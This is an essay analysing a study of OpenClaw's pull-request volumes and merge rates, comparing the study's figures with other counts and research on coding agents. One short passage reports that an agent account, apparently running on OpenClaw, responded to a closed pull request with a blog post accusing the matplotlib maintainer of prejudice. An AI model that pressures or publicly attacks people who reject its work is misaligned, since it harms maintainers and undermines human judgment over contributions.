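# Greptile's study of pull requests on OpenClaw

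## OpenClaw, Greptile and how pull requests work

Rahul Bathija's *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* is a short analysis of the changes that people proposed to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and published the study on 8 May 2026. By his count, proposals rose from two a week in December 2025 to 3,400 a week by February, while the share that the project accepted fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. He took this as a preview of how people may contribute to open-source software in future.

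### From a copy of the code to a merge

A pull request, or PR, is a proposed change to a project's code. Anyone may read, copy and alter open-source software, but only a project's maintainers can accept changes to the official version. Most open-source projects, including OpenClaw, keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores each project in a repository, which contains the project's files and a record of every past change.

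Suppose a user finds a bug and wants to fix it. She makes her own copy of the repository, called a fork, and edits the code there, which leaves the original unchanged. When the fix works, she opens a pull request, asking the maintainers to pull her edits into the project. GitHub shows her title and description, the edits line by line against the existing code, and a space for discussion. Opening the request usually also starts automated tests, in which a server builds the software with her change, runs the project's test programs and reports any failures. The tests catch only breakage that somebody thought to write a test for, and they don't show whether the project should want the change.

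A maintainer judges that in review by reading the edits and perhaps trying them out. The maintainer asks for corrections, which the contributor makes in her fork before the tests run again. There may be several rounds. If all goes well, the maintainer merges the pull request and the edits become part of the project; otherwise the maintainer closes it. Many pull requests are neither merged nor closed and stay open. The merge rate is the share of opened pull requests that GitHub records as merged, so an unread pull request lowers it as much as a rejected one.

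A small repair to OpenClaw took this path in 2026. On the project's browser control page, long names of stored secrets (passwords and keys) ran into the next column. Kip (2026), in *The Clawtributor*, described how a screenshot of the fault led to a bug report, and then to a few lines of styling code and a set of browser tests, which the project merged. Kip is an AI agent that runs on OpenClaw for its owner, Ben Welsh. The same GitHub account had four more pull requests waiting in mid-September, the oldest of which was numbered more than 43,000 below the merged one. GitHub numbers a project's pull requests and bug reports in a single sequence, so tens of thousands of newer items had arrived while it waited.

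### The cost of writing and the cost of reviewing

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests code, and can open pull requests, with little or no human help. Before coding agents, a contributor had to find the right place in an unfamiliar codebase, understand it, write the change and get it to run. This could take anywhere from an evening to two weeks, and the effort kept most people from proposing changes they did not much care about. A coding agent can do the same work from a sentence or two of instruction, often in minutes, and one person can run many at once.

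Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, calls the pull requests the project now receives "prompt requests". He used the term in an interview with several of the project's maintainers, which GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* summarised in August 2026. Josh Lehman, one of those maintainers, recalled contributors with several hundred pull requests each, who ran automated set-ups that searched the project for anything to fix. The ease of producing pull requests also has a good side. According to Vincent Koc, the project's chief architect, a good proportion of the first-time pull requests that the project merged came from people who are not developers and had one specific problem to solve.

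Maintainers' work has not shrunk as much as contributors' work. They still have to check that the problem is real, that no one else has already fixed it, that the fix works in cases the tests miss, and that the project wants to maintain the new code long after the contributor has gone. Reviewers could once tell a good deal from how a submission looked, but now a change may have tidy formatting, passing tests and a confident description even if no human thought about it. "Nobody cares if you wrote the code or not," Steinberger said in the same interview. Maintainers want to know whether the contributor considered how the feature fits the rest of the project. Since the code alone may not show this, they value screenshots and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent, which also take time to review.

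If each pull request took ten minutes to read, 3,400 a week would take about 570 hours, which is full-time work for fourteen people. The ten minutes is only an illustration, because GitHub published the maintainers' impressions of the load but no timings.

Refusing a pull request can also take time. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a plainly AI-generated pull request from an account that seemed to run on OpenClaw. The account responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who follows OpenClaw on his blog. Willison thought an agent could have done this unprompted, but noted that its owner could just as easily have told it to.

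AI can also read code, which narrows the gap between the effort of writing a pull request and the effort of reviewing it. Val Alexander, another OpenClaw maintainer, runs GitHub's Copilot on pull requests that come from AI, and the project has since added its own review bots. These tools reduce how much maintainers have to read. But as long as a person makes the final decision and is responsible when the software goes wrong, that person's time limits how many pull requests a project can review carefully.

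Bathija wrote that many of OpenClaw's pull requests were "low-effort slop", often the output of people's coding agents. He did not define "slop" or say how many pull requests he meant. The term usually means low-quality AI-generated work that someone submits with little thought or checking. The complaint is about the lack of care, and an agent's pull request can be good, as the repair to the control page was. A pull request that fails to merge is not necessarily slop either. A careful change may go unmerged because someone else made the same change first, or because the maintainers do not want the feature.

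### OpenClaw's first year

OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It connects the computer to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which the user normally gets from another company. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, describes the earliest version as a background program that received a WhatsApp message and acted on it by running commands, handling files and calling on other software. Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded the software company PSPDFKit, began OpenClaw as a weekend project. Fortune (2026) reported that he kept going because his agents started to solve problems he had not programmed them for, such as transcribing voice messages.

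He first published the code on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a "WhatsApp relay". Willison recovered the later names from the history of the project's README, the file that introduces a repository to visitors. The project became CLAWDIS on 3 December and Clawdbot in January 2026. On 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, it became Moltbot. It became OpenClaw on 30 January. Li and colleagues start with Clawdbot and date the last change to 29 January. The README's history is better evidence for the first name. The dates may differ because the final renaming was made at 3:15 a.m. Central European Time, when it was still the 29th in America.

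The study's starting figure, two pull requests a week in December, dates from when the project was about a month old and had a name that few people had heard. Li and colleagues write that Steinberger was then its sole maintainer, and that the project opened up to contributions around the time it became OpenClaw.

In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would take over the project. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month running it, according to Fortune. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also contacted him, but he chose OpenAI for access to its newest technology. The foundation launched in July as an American non-profit. In the announcement, OpenClaw listed OpenAI among the major donors and said that Steinberger would keep making the decisions, especially the technical ones. OpenClaw also introduced its first full-time staff, which means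 it had no full-time team of its own to review the surge of pull requests in early 2026.

The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August, after nearly seven weeks without a release. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counted over 16,000 pull requests in the release, from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. These were roughly half of all the pull requests that OpenClaw had ever merged, so a large part of what the project has accepted went in after the study appeared.

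### What "fastest-growing" measures

Bathija and GitHub both call OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. The claim is usually based on its stars. A star is a bookmark that users add by clicking a button on a repository's page, either to save it or to show approval. In *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project*, a note on the tracking site Star History, Tianzhou declared that OpenClaw had set the record for star growth. It had just passed 224,000 stars, while the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had 218,000.

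That was in late February. Li and colleagues report that the project had gained 60,000 stars in the four days after it was last renamed, and that on 3 March it overtook React, a widely used tool for building web pages, to become the most-starred software on GitHub. Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) placed OpenClaw sixth overall on 19 May, eleven days after the study, with 372,800 stars. It was not first because some repositories with more stars hold links or teaching material and little or no software.

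Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) gives the latest count, about 394,500 stars in mid-November. The project had gained about 80 stars a day over the preceding two months, compared with about 17,000 a day at its peak, so "fastest-growing" describes it as it was in early 2026.

Starring a project takes one click and involves no commitment. In mid-February, when OpenClaw had 196,000 stars, Willison put the number of code contributors at 600. The record therefore reflects attention, and that much attention would bring a project many pull requests even without AI. But everyone who gets OpenClaw running also has an agent that may be able to write pull requests, including to OpenClaw itself.

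### Greptile's business and its interest

Greptile sells AI agents that review pull requests. According to Greptile's *The AI Code Reviewer*, the product first maps the files and functions in the customer's code and how they depend on one another. Several agents then examine each pull request in parallel, checking for other parts of the program that the change could break. The system also adapts to a team's standards using comments from the team's engineers. A companion product runs the changed program in an isolated environment to find bugs that appear only when it runs.

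Greptile charges by the review. In December 2026, its *Pricing* listed a basic review at one dollar and the most expensive kind at ten, with free use for qualifying non-commercial open-source projects. OpenClaw may well qualify for free use, but Greptile does not say whether it does. Greptile advertises OpenClaw among the well-known repositories that use its product, with an example of a bug its agents caught in OpenClaw's code for handling plugin-loading errors.

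Reviewing the project's pull requests gave the company what Bathija calls a front-row seat. Greptile also has a financial interest in the subject, because it charges by the review and stands to earn more if pull requests multiply and maintainers cannot check them all. It expected this to happen before OpenClaw existed. Gupta (2025), in *Series A and Greptile v3*, announced $25 million of investment in September 2025 and argued that people and agents were writing more code than ever and that the means of checking it were not keeping up. SiliconANGLE's *Greptile bags $25M in funding to take on CodeRabbit and Graphite* (2025) likewise presented the company as an answer to a bottleneck created by AI coding tools. Greptile has since raised another $50 million. The study ends by calling for better tools for identity, reputation and the validation of contributions, the last of which Greptile sells.

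This doesn't make the counts wrong. OpenClaw's pull requests are public, so anyone willing to take the time can recount them. An author with a stake in the findings can more easily influence them by choosing which weeks to compare and what to call the pull requests that were not merged.

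## How many pull requests arrived and how many were merged

Bathija reported a sharp fall in OpenClaw's merge rate after the spike in pull requests, and it would be easy to conclude that the project began to accept less. If his percentages for before and after the spike apply to the same weeks as his counts, it accepted far more:

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests opened per week | 2 | 3,400 |
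| Merge rate | about 48% | under 9.3% |
| Merged per week | about 1 | up to 316 |
| Not merged per week | about 1 | at least 3,084 |

By these figures, merges rose about three-hundredfold while the merge rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Most of the strain on maintainers came from the 3,000 pull requests in the last row, which they had to either read or leave waiting.

Bathija gives one example of an individual contributor, who submitted 106 pull requests in a single day with a median of three seconds between submissions. Nobody fills in titles and descriptions by hand at that speed, so a program must have submitted them. The timing doesn't show how long the changes took to prepare, since the contributor could have worked on them for a month and uploaded them all at once. At 3,400 pull requests a week, the daily average would be about 486, and this one person's submissions would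 make up more than a fifth of that.

Contributors like this can also distort the merge rate. Suppose one person opens 106 pull requests and the project merges none, while ten other people open one each and the project merges all ten. The merge rate is 10 out of 116, or 8.6%, although ten of the eleven contributors succeeded. Josh Lehman recalls contributors with several hundred pull requests each, which suggests that the effect on OpenClaw was more than trivial. Bathija does not report how many of the actual 106 pull requests the project merged, or what share of contributors had at least one merged.

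### Checks on the volume

Figures that Steinberger gave in a conference talk in April 2026 support this volume. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026) summarises the talk, in which he put the total at close to 30,000 pull requests, with nearly 2,000 contributors, for a project then five months old. If nearly all of those pull requests came after 1 February, the average was between 2,400 and 3,600 a week, depending on which day in April his total refers to.

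GitHub numbers pull requests and issues (bug reports and suggestions) in a single sequence, which gives a second check. OpenClaw's *landpr.md* (2026), a set of instructions for merging pull requests, includes an edit numbered 32,279 and dated 3 March. OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026), a page of statistics from the project's clean-up bot, lists items numbered up to about 75,590 on 1 May. That is about 43,300 new items in 59 days, or 5,100 a week. If roughly half of all items were pull requests, as Steinberger's total implies, about 2,500 pull requests would have arrived each week in March and April.

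The sequence reached 100,000 on 4 July, 222 days after Steinberger first published the code. Issues and pull requests together therefore arrived at about 2,700 a week between May and July, half the spring rate. Bathija's 3,400 is thus believable for February, at the height of the surge, but does not represent an ordinary week later on.

### What Bathija leaves out

The merge rates are harder to check than the volume. Bathija does not give the dates his data cover or the number of pull requests used to calculate either percentage. He also does not explain whether he counted open pull requests as unmerged, whether he included maintainers and bots, or how he decided which changes AI agents had written.

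A study can describe its pull request data briefly. *pymatgen* (2026), an account of a software library for materials science, gives the collection date (8 September 2026), the number of pull requests (2,494, all merged before 2026) and the rule for excluding bots. The blog post *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip* (dparkmit, 2026) gives its sample as about 143,000 pull requests to eighteen AI projects, all from people outside the project teams, and explains its method and caveats at the end.

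The missing dates weaken the 48% figure most. At two pull requests a week, OpenClaw would have received only about eleven between its first publication on 24 November and the end of December, and one merge more or less would have moved the rate by nine points. But a rate that rounds to 48% requires at least 21 pull requests (10 of 21 merged). Unless Bathija rounded very loosely, his "before" period ran into January, when pull requests were arriving much faster.

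Steinberger's own recollection supports this. In a podcast interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The creator of Clawd*, he said he thought he had already merged 500 pull requests. Metacast's *The creator of Clawd* (2026), a listing for the same episode, dates it to 28 January. If 500 was about right and the project merged 48% of pull requests, contributors had opened more than a thousand before February. Most of the 500 merges must have happened in January, at well over a hundred a week. The rise from that rate to 316 a week is less than threefold. The three-hundredfold rise in the table is calculated correctly, but it starts from a month when hardly anyone knew the project existed.

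The merge rate cannot have stayed as low as 9.3% for long, so the end date of that figure matters too. By Rudolph's figures, OpenClaw had merged roughly 16,000 pull requests by about mid-July, before the work that went into version 2.0. At a 9.3% merge rate, that would have required about 172,000 pull requests, but the project had received only 100,000 issues and pull requests combined by early July. The rate must have risen in the spring or early summer. By the autumn, according to Trendshift's figures, OpenClaw was merging about 3,600 pull requests a week, more than it had received in a week in February.

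The effect of undecided pull requests on the merge rate depends on when Bathija collected his data. MEXC's *AI Analysis Reveals 2,000 Hours of Wasted Developer Time in OpenClaw Project* (2026) reported in mid-February that the company VectorCertain had examined all 3,434 pull requests then open. (This is a backlog at one moment, while Bathija's similar figure of 3,400 is weekly.) If he took his sample that week, and 7,000 pull requests had come in since the spike, a merge rate of 9.3% would mean 651 merges. With 3,434 still open, the maintainers would have decided only 3,566 and merged 18% of those, about twice the published rate.

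By late April, leaving out open pull requests would have made little difference. BestHub's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* put the backlog at just over 4,000 pull requests, out of a total that Steinberger had placed near 30,000. Excluding that backlog would raise a 9.3% merge rate only to about 10.7%. Researchers often exclude open pull requests. For example, *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the nf-core collection of scientific software, compares merged pull requests only with those closed without merging.

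The merge rate can depend even more on whose pull requests are counted. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) examines Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing. Project members and owners had 90.82% of their pull requests merged, compared with 84.40% for other authors. The odds of a merge for a bot's pull request were less than a quarter of those for other pull requests. Drafts, which an author marks as unfinished, had a merge rate of 1.17%, compared with 87.80% for the rest. A project that receives many drafts will therefore have a low merge rate even if its reviewers reject very few pull requests.

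OpenClaw's maintainers were also busy contributors. *OpenClaw Maintainer Activity* (2026), an automated daily report, covers 11 May, three days after Bathija's post. It lists 131 pull requests opened and 146 merged across all the project's repositories, with 70 of the merges under Steinberger's name. The totals may be incomplete, and the report does not separate changes Steinberger wrote from those he merged for other people. If he wrote most of the 70, excluding maintainers would remove about half of the day's merges. Merges can outnumber new pull requests on a given day, despite the 9.3% merge rate, because maintainers clear older pull requests and add their own.

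The three-second gaps are good evidence of automation in one case. For the rest, Bathija's only claim about AI authorship is the word "often". He may well be right, given what the maintainers have described, but he doesn't count the AI-written pull requests, so his post can't show that they fared worse than others.

### Good pull requests that go unmerged

A shortage of reviewers could by itself produce a merge rate as low as OpenClaw's 9.3%, without any fall in the quality of pull requests. A full-time reviewer who spent ten minutes on each pull request would get through 240 of the week's 3,400. Even if all 240 deserved merging and were merged, the merge rate would be 7%. OpenClaw had no full-time staff of its own in February.

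Reviewer shortages also held up pull requests before this surge. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), which analyses 14,234 stalled pull requests from 19 popular projects, cites earlier research that listed ten main obstacles, including too few reviews from maintainers, difficulty answering reviewers' comments, and difficulty fixing failed automated tests. *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) found that merges had not kept pace with submissions at PyTorch either, a widely used library for building AI systems.

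The quality of pull requests on OpenClaw appears to have fallen as well. In the January interview Versolexis transcribed, Steinberger complained that their overall code quality had gone "down a lot" because people were letting AI write code without understanding the project's design. He gave no numbers, but his opinion deserves weight because he was the person reading them. Low quality and a shortage of reviewers probably both lowered the merge rate, and we can't tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

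Steinberger also discouraged some pull requests that may have been correct. When someone sent him a few small fixes, he asked them not to, because reviewing the fixes took him ten times as long as typing "Fix" into his own coding agent and waiting a few minutes. For a feature, he preferred a careful written description to give the agent. A maintainer who works this way may decline a correct pull request because redoing the work is faster, which would have made little sense when writing code was the slow part.

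How a project records merges also affects its measured merge rate. PyTorch's count relies on a "Merged" label, which the project's systems failed to attach properly in 2022. This caused a false blip in the rate, though the maintainers hadn't changed how they judged contributions.

### Changes that maintainers rewrite

A similar problem could affect OpenClaw, because its maintainers often rework what contributors send. "I rewrite every pull request," Steinberger said in January. He said he thanks the contributor, gives the pull request to his agent as a starting point, and then designs the feature as he sees fit. If he added the result as his own new change and closed the original, GitHub would show a rejected pull request even though the contributor's idea was now in the software. Lehman told GitHub that OpenClaw was the first project where he had seen maintainers routinely edit submissions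 themselves.

Whether GitHub then shows the original pull request as merged or closed depends on how the maintainer edits it, and OpenClaw had written instructions for this. In the version dated 3 March, the maintainer's agent starts with a copy of the contributor's code, brings it up to date with the main code, makes any fixes, adds tests and runs the project's checks. It then sends the altered code back to the contributor's branch, the line of work attached to the pull request, and merges from there. GitHub therefore records a merge even if the maintainer's side rewrote most of the code. The stated goal is that the pull request "must end in GitHub state = MERGED (never CLOSED)".

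The procedure existed before March, since the March edit only changed its wording. Rewriting did not lower the merge rate for pull requests that went through this procedure. But people may not always have followed it, and the repeated warning suggests that maintainers or their agents had sometimes closed pull requests they should have merged.

Some closed pull requests contained changes that the project already had. The ClawSweeper dashboard labels these closures "implemented_on_main", meaning that the main version of the code already includes the change. Its list of recent closures on 1 May shows eight pull requests, three of them closed for this reason. All eight belong to ClawHub, the project's collection of add-ons, so they are weak evidence about OpenClaw's main repository. The label also does not distinguish a maintainer's rewrite of the same pull request from another person's independent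 fix.

Nobody appears to have published a count of rewritten pull requests that were closed, but a researcher should be able to make one from the project's history. OpenClaw's *Merge branch 'main' into fix/cron-short-id-matching* includes a copy of the project's working rules, under which maintainers should put the pull request's number and a thank-you to its author in the description of the final change. The researcher could collect those numbers, look up each pull request and count those GitHub lists as closed. Adding that count to the merges would give a better estimate of how many contributions the project used, but not of how much of the contributors' own code survived.

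## Merge rates by contributor history and type of change

Bathija also found that OpenClaw's merge rate was 8.2% for first-timers, 10.3% for contributors with two to five pull requests, and 18.6% for contributors with "5+". The rate was 9% for features, which add new capabilities, and 35% for refactors, which reorganise existing code without changing what it does.

He took the first comparison to mean that OpenClaw already filters contributors by reputation. There is good reason to expect this, because coding agents have made tidy code easy to produce, while a record of useful changes still takes time to build. A maintainer who can read only part of the queue would sensibly start with people whose earlier changes worked.

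Bathija took the second comparison to mean that projects now reward a deep understanding of their code. To reorganise code safely, a contributor has to know what else depends on it, whereas an agent can add a feature from a one-line request. He concluded that the changes that pass review are increasingly "the ones an agent can't do alone".

Bathija's example comes from another project, claude-mem, which gives the coding agent Claude Code a memory. Claude-mem passes a record of the agent's actions to a second AI session that observes the first. Bathija argues that a developer who understood this design could turn it into a checklist for an agent, while an agent told only to "build a memory system" would not come up with it. He may well be right, but a memory system is a new feature, so the example doesn't help explain why refactors did better.

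### How many pull requests came from repeat contributors

The last two groups overlap, since both include people with exactly five pull requests. Bathija probably meant six or more. It is less clear whether he counted as first-timers only people who ever opened one pull request, or also included the first pull requests of people who later opened more.

His percentages do limit how large each group can have been. Suppose the three groups cover all the pull requests opened after the spike, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares that came from first-timers, the middle group and the 5+ group. The overall merge rate was at most 9.3%, so:

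8.2*a* + 10.3*b* + 18.6*c* ≤ 9.3, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

The 5+ group's share is largest if the middle group is empty, because the middle group also raises the average above 8.2. Setting *b* to zero gives:

8.2(1 − *c*) + 18.6*c* ≤ 9.3

*c* ≤ (9.3 − 8.2) / (18.6 − 8.2) = 0.106

The 5+ group therefore supplied at most about 11% of pull requests, and first-timers supplied at least 48%. If the middle group supplied 30%, the limit for the 5+ group falls to 4.5%. Rounding in the published percentages could move these limits by a few points.

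An 11% limit is hard to reconcile with Josh Lehman's memory of contributors who had several hundred pull requests each. Steinberger's total in April was close to 30,000, and 11% of that is about 3,300. Eleven people with 300 each would account for all of those, leaving none for the maintainers or anyone else with six or more pull requests. Lehman said only "some contributors", so there may have been more or fewer than eleven.

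A separate count from April also fits badly with Bathija's figures. *openclaw-pr-report* (evalstate, 2026), a dashboard by an employee of the AI company Hugging Face, counted 1,610 pull requests from 635 contributors over seven days. Each contributor can have only one first pull request, so first-timers supplied at most 635 of the 1,610, or 39%, which is below the 48% that Bathija's figures require. But the project had already merged 250 of the 1,610, or 15.5%, with 893 still open. If the overall merge rate was that high, the limit on the 5+ group rises to about 70% and is no longer very informative.

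February may have brought more newcomers. If first-timers supplied 48% of 30,000 pull requests, about 14,000 people had submitted one by April, and at a merge rate of 8.2%, nearly 1,200 of them succeeded on their first attempt. Steinberger's figure of nearly 2,000 contributors roughly fits this if he counted people with merged code, since others would have succeeded on a later attempt. Or Bathija may have averaged over people rather than pull requests, so that someone with 300 failures counted only once. The group rates would then not have to average 9.3%, and the 11% limit would not apply.

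### Why people with more pull requests had a higher merge rate

The 5+ group's merge rate was 2.3 times that of first-time contributors, but more than 80% of its pull requests went unmerged. This suggests that any filtering by reputation on OpenClaw was weak.

The group may also combine people with very different merge rates. Suppose a maintainer opens 70 pull requests and merges 63, while someone with an automated setup opens 300 and gets 6 merged. Their combined merge rate is 18.6%, although the maintainer's own rate is 90% and the automated contributor's is 2%.

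Maintainers would easily qualify for the 5+ group if Bathija counted them. Ayaan Zaidi, who looks after OpenClaw's Telegram connection, opened ten pull requests on 11 May alone, according to *OpenClaw Maintainer Activity*. If OpenClaw's maintainers wrote about one in eight of the group's pull requests and had about 91% of them merged, as members and owners did at Galaxy, everyone else in the group could have had the same 8.2% merge rate as first-timers.

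People with the right to merge can merge their own pull requests. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of developers' output as they gained and lost access to newer AI models, checked who had merged a sample of 2,019 pull requests. In 95% of cases it was the developer who had opened the pull request, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. OpenClaw may have worked differently, but a high merge rate among people who can approve their own changes is not evidence of how reviewers treat reputation.

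If the gap remained after a recount that excluded maintainers, it might be because maintainers favour people they know, contributors improve with practice, or contributors who were good from the start are more likely to stay.

There is some evidence that maintainers favoured contributors with an established record. Vincent Koc told GitHub that the project had badges showing how many pull requests a person had merged, and that maintainers treated them as a sign of trust. The maintainers also have a tool that checks the age and activity of a contributor's account. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *openclaw-pr-maintainer* (2026), a security audit of the tool, describes this as a way to tell legitimate accounts from bots. The audit dates from 16 May, after Bathija's post, so the maintainers may not have had the tool during the surge. Still, they clearly paid attention to contributors' records, which makes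 Bathija's explanation believable.

Other projects have larger gaps. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems*, a study of nf-core, compared the odds of a merge, meaning the number of merged pull requests divided by the number closed without merging. After adjustment for other features of the pull request, past contributors had odds 7.7 times as high as the comparison group, and members and owners had odds 18.9 times as high. The corresponding ratio between OpenClaw's 5+ group and its first-timers is about 2.6, but the comparison is rough because the nf-core study left out open pull requests. The nf-core results can't settle whether maintainers favour established contributors either, unless the adjustment accounted for code quality.

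Practice could help because newcomers have a lot to learn about how a project works. In its guide *Submitting a PR* (6 February 2026), OpenClaw asked contributors to search for existing fixes, give evidence that the change worked and include the code word "lobster-biscuit" to show they had read it. A researcher could use the code word to check whether people who followed the guide did better, but the test would not be clean because an agent can also read the guide and add the word.

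The third explanation requires good contributors to stay longer than others. dparkmit found no sign that success encourages people to stay at LiteLLM, an open-source AI project, where 41.9% of people came back after their first pull request was merged and 41.4% came back after it was rejected. Good contributors might still stay for other reasons, such as relying on the software at work, and one project is not much evidence about OpenClaw.

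The project's public history could help to separate these explanations. A researcher could look at only the first pull requests from people outside the team who eventually opened six or more. If the project merged 18.6% of those, the gap existed before anyone had a reputation or practice on OpenClaw. If it merged only 8.2%, and these contributors did better over time, the gap must have developed later. In that case, comparing their merge rates before and after the badges appeared would help to distinguish the team's favour from the contributors' growing skill.

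### OpenClaw's rules for features and refactors

The gap between features and refactors is larger, but OpenClaw had different written rules for the two. In dated versions of its contribution guide, preserved in a public mirror of its repository, OpenClaw (2026) invited people to open pull requests straight away for bugs and small fixes, but asked them to start a discussion first for new features or architectural changes.

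The request that contributors ask before sending a feature is on a line dated 30 January 2026, the day of the project's final renaming, which would have changed the web address in that line. The lines around it date from 2 January, so the request is probably that old too. It was certainly in place before February, so anyone who sent a feature without asking after that had skipped a step.

Maintainers could also turn down a well-made feature because they did not want it. According to OpenClaw Report, a site about the project, OpenClaw's published list of things it will not merge includes new core skills that could instead be add-ons on ClawHub, and frameworks in which agents manage other agents. OpenClaw's stated priorities put security, bug fixes and reliable setup ahead of support for more AI models and messaging apps, so even a contributor who understood the code perfectly could propose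 a low-priority change.

Duplicate submissions and slow decisions could also hold down the merge rate for features. When ten people submit the same feature, the project can merge at most one of their pull requests, so the rate for that group cannot exceed 10% however good the code is. Features may also wait longer for a decision. At nf-core, pull requests labelled as enhancements were among the slowest to merge. If Bathija counted open pull requests as unmerged, such a delay would have lowered the rate for features more than for other changes.

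OpenClaw's rules on refactors became stricter during the spring. In its guide of 6 February, the project told contributors to "avoid broad refactors" but gave them a template for submitting one, with space to confirm that the software's behaviour had not changed. On 17 February, OpenClaw (2026) limited each pull request to one topic and said that maintainers would review changes of more than about 5,000 lines only in exceptional circumstances. Neither the mid-February version of the main contribution guide nor the one released on 8 March mentioned refactors.

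By 22 March, OpenClaw had changed its main guide to tell people not to open refactor-only pull requests unless a maintainer had explicitly asked for one as part of a concrete fix. From then on, merged refactors should have come mainly from maintainers or people they had invited.

This could explain the 35% only if the ban was in force during the period Bathija studied, and he doesn't give the dates. If his data stop at the end of February, the ban had not begun. If they run from the start of February until he published on 8 May, the ban covered seven to nine of the fourteen weeks. It could have raised or lowered the merge rate, because some people would read the rule and stop sending refactors, while others would miss it and send refactors that the project then closed.

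Even without the ban, maintainers could account for much of the gap. The merge rates imply that refactors were rare. If every other kind of change had a merge rate of at least 9%, refactors made up at most (9.3 − 9) / (35 − 9) of all pull requests, or about 1%. Allowing for rounding in the 9% figure raises this limit to about 3%. In a week with 3,400 pull requests, these limits correspond to roughly 35 and 105 refactors, of which the project would have merged about 12 and 37.

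A few maintainers could have written that many. Steinberger's work on 11 May included cleaning up code for readability, although the daily report does not show how many of the 70 merges under his name were of that kind. If maintainers wrote about a third of all refactors and had 90% of them merged, everyone else's refactors would have been merged at no higher a rate than features. The one-third share is an unchecked guess, but Bathija could check it by splitting the refactors by author.

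He also gives no merge rate for bug fixes, which would allow a fairer comparison. The guide invited fixes from anyone without prior discussion, and a good fix often requires a close understanding of existing code. If fixes from outsiders had a much higher merge rate than features, that would support his view better than the refactors do, though it could also mean that the project wanted fixes more.

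### What coding agents get merged elsewhere

Because Bathija did not count AI-written changes, his figures cannot show what agents are unable to do. Agents may have written most of the merged refactors. Steinberger routinely gives coding work to his own agent, and a maintainer who directs an agent through a refactor supplies the knowledge of the codebase while the agent writes the code. This would fit Bathija's remark that "the thinking matters a lot more than the typing", but it would not show how much of the thinking a person had to do.

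Researchers studying coding agents' pull requests have found smaller differences between types of change. Much of this work uses AIDev, a public dataset of agents' GitHub pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found merge rates of 84.0% for chores (routine upkeep) and 82.1% for documentation, compared with 66.1% for features. The lowest rate, 55.4%, was for changes meant to make software run faster.

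Features did relatively badly there too, as Bathija would expect. Changes meant to make a program faster did worst, though they usually require a good understanding of the existing code to avoid breaking it. They may have failed because agents lacked that understanding, which would support his view of agents, but they do not support the idea that work requiring deep knowledge is more likely to be merged. The study suggests that agents do best on well-structured tasks, but notes that reviewers may simply be less strict about documentation.

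*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives separate figures for refactors and bug fixes:

| Coding agent | Bug fixes merged | Refactors merged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex | 82% | 80% |
| Cursor | 68% | 65% |
| Claude | 57% | 50% |
| Devin | 43% | 57% |
| Copilot | 42% | 48% |

Refactors had a higher merge rate than fixes for Devin and Copilot, and a lower one for the other three agents. Projects merged four in five of Codex's refactors, which suggests that agents can do this kind of work, at least with a person directing them. Codex's features also had a merge rate above 80%, so its refactors had no advantage over features.

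These high rates call for caution because the person running the agent may also have merged its work, as most authors did in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Merge rates also vary between studies. Copilot's overall rate is 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* but 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*. Comparing types of change within one study is safer than comparing either figure with OpenClaw's 9.3%.

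Refactors did not have the same advantage in mobile apps. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that features and refactors were among the agent-written changes that Android projects accepted least often. Those projects merged all the translation work, 88% of user interface changes and 75% of fixes. In iOS projects, the merge rate was similar for every type of change.

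Newcomers can also do well with features when the project has asked for the work. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) examined 1,117 pull requests for tasks that maintainers in 30 popular projects had labelled as suitable for beginners. The projects merged 68.7% of the bug fixes and about 54% of the features. The amount of code, the number of files changed and the length of the description were not significantly associated with success.

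Those newcomers are unlikely to have known the codebases deeply, yet their features had six times the merge rate of OpenClaw's. The comparison is rough, since the projects were under less pressure and the overall merge rate for these tasks fell from 61.9% in the study's second year to 42.2% in its fourth. But a maintainer has already agreed that a beginner's task should be done, and many of the features sent to OpenClaw probably lacked that agreement. Bathija could test how much this mattered by comparing merge rates for features that contributors had first discussed with the maintainers and features that they had not.

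## Duplicate pull requests and diversity of thought

People may send a project the same change without knowing about each other, and Bathija gives three examples from OpenClaw. At least ten people tried to add SearXNG, a search engine that users can run themselves, and four of them titled their pull requests "feat(web-search): add SearXNG as a search provider". Six people fixed the same bug in how OpenClaw handled language and region settings for the search engine Brave, and two of them used identical titles, 94 minutes apart. Five people found the same deadlock, a fault in which parts of a program wait for each other and none can continue.

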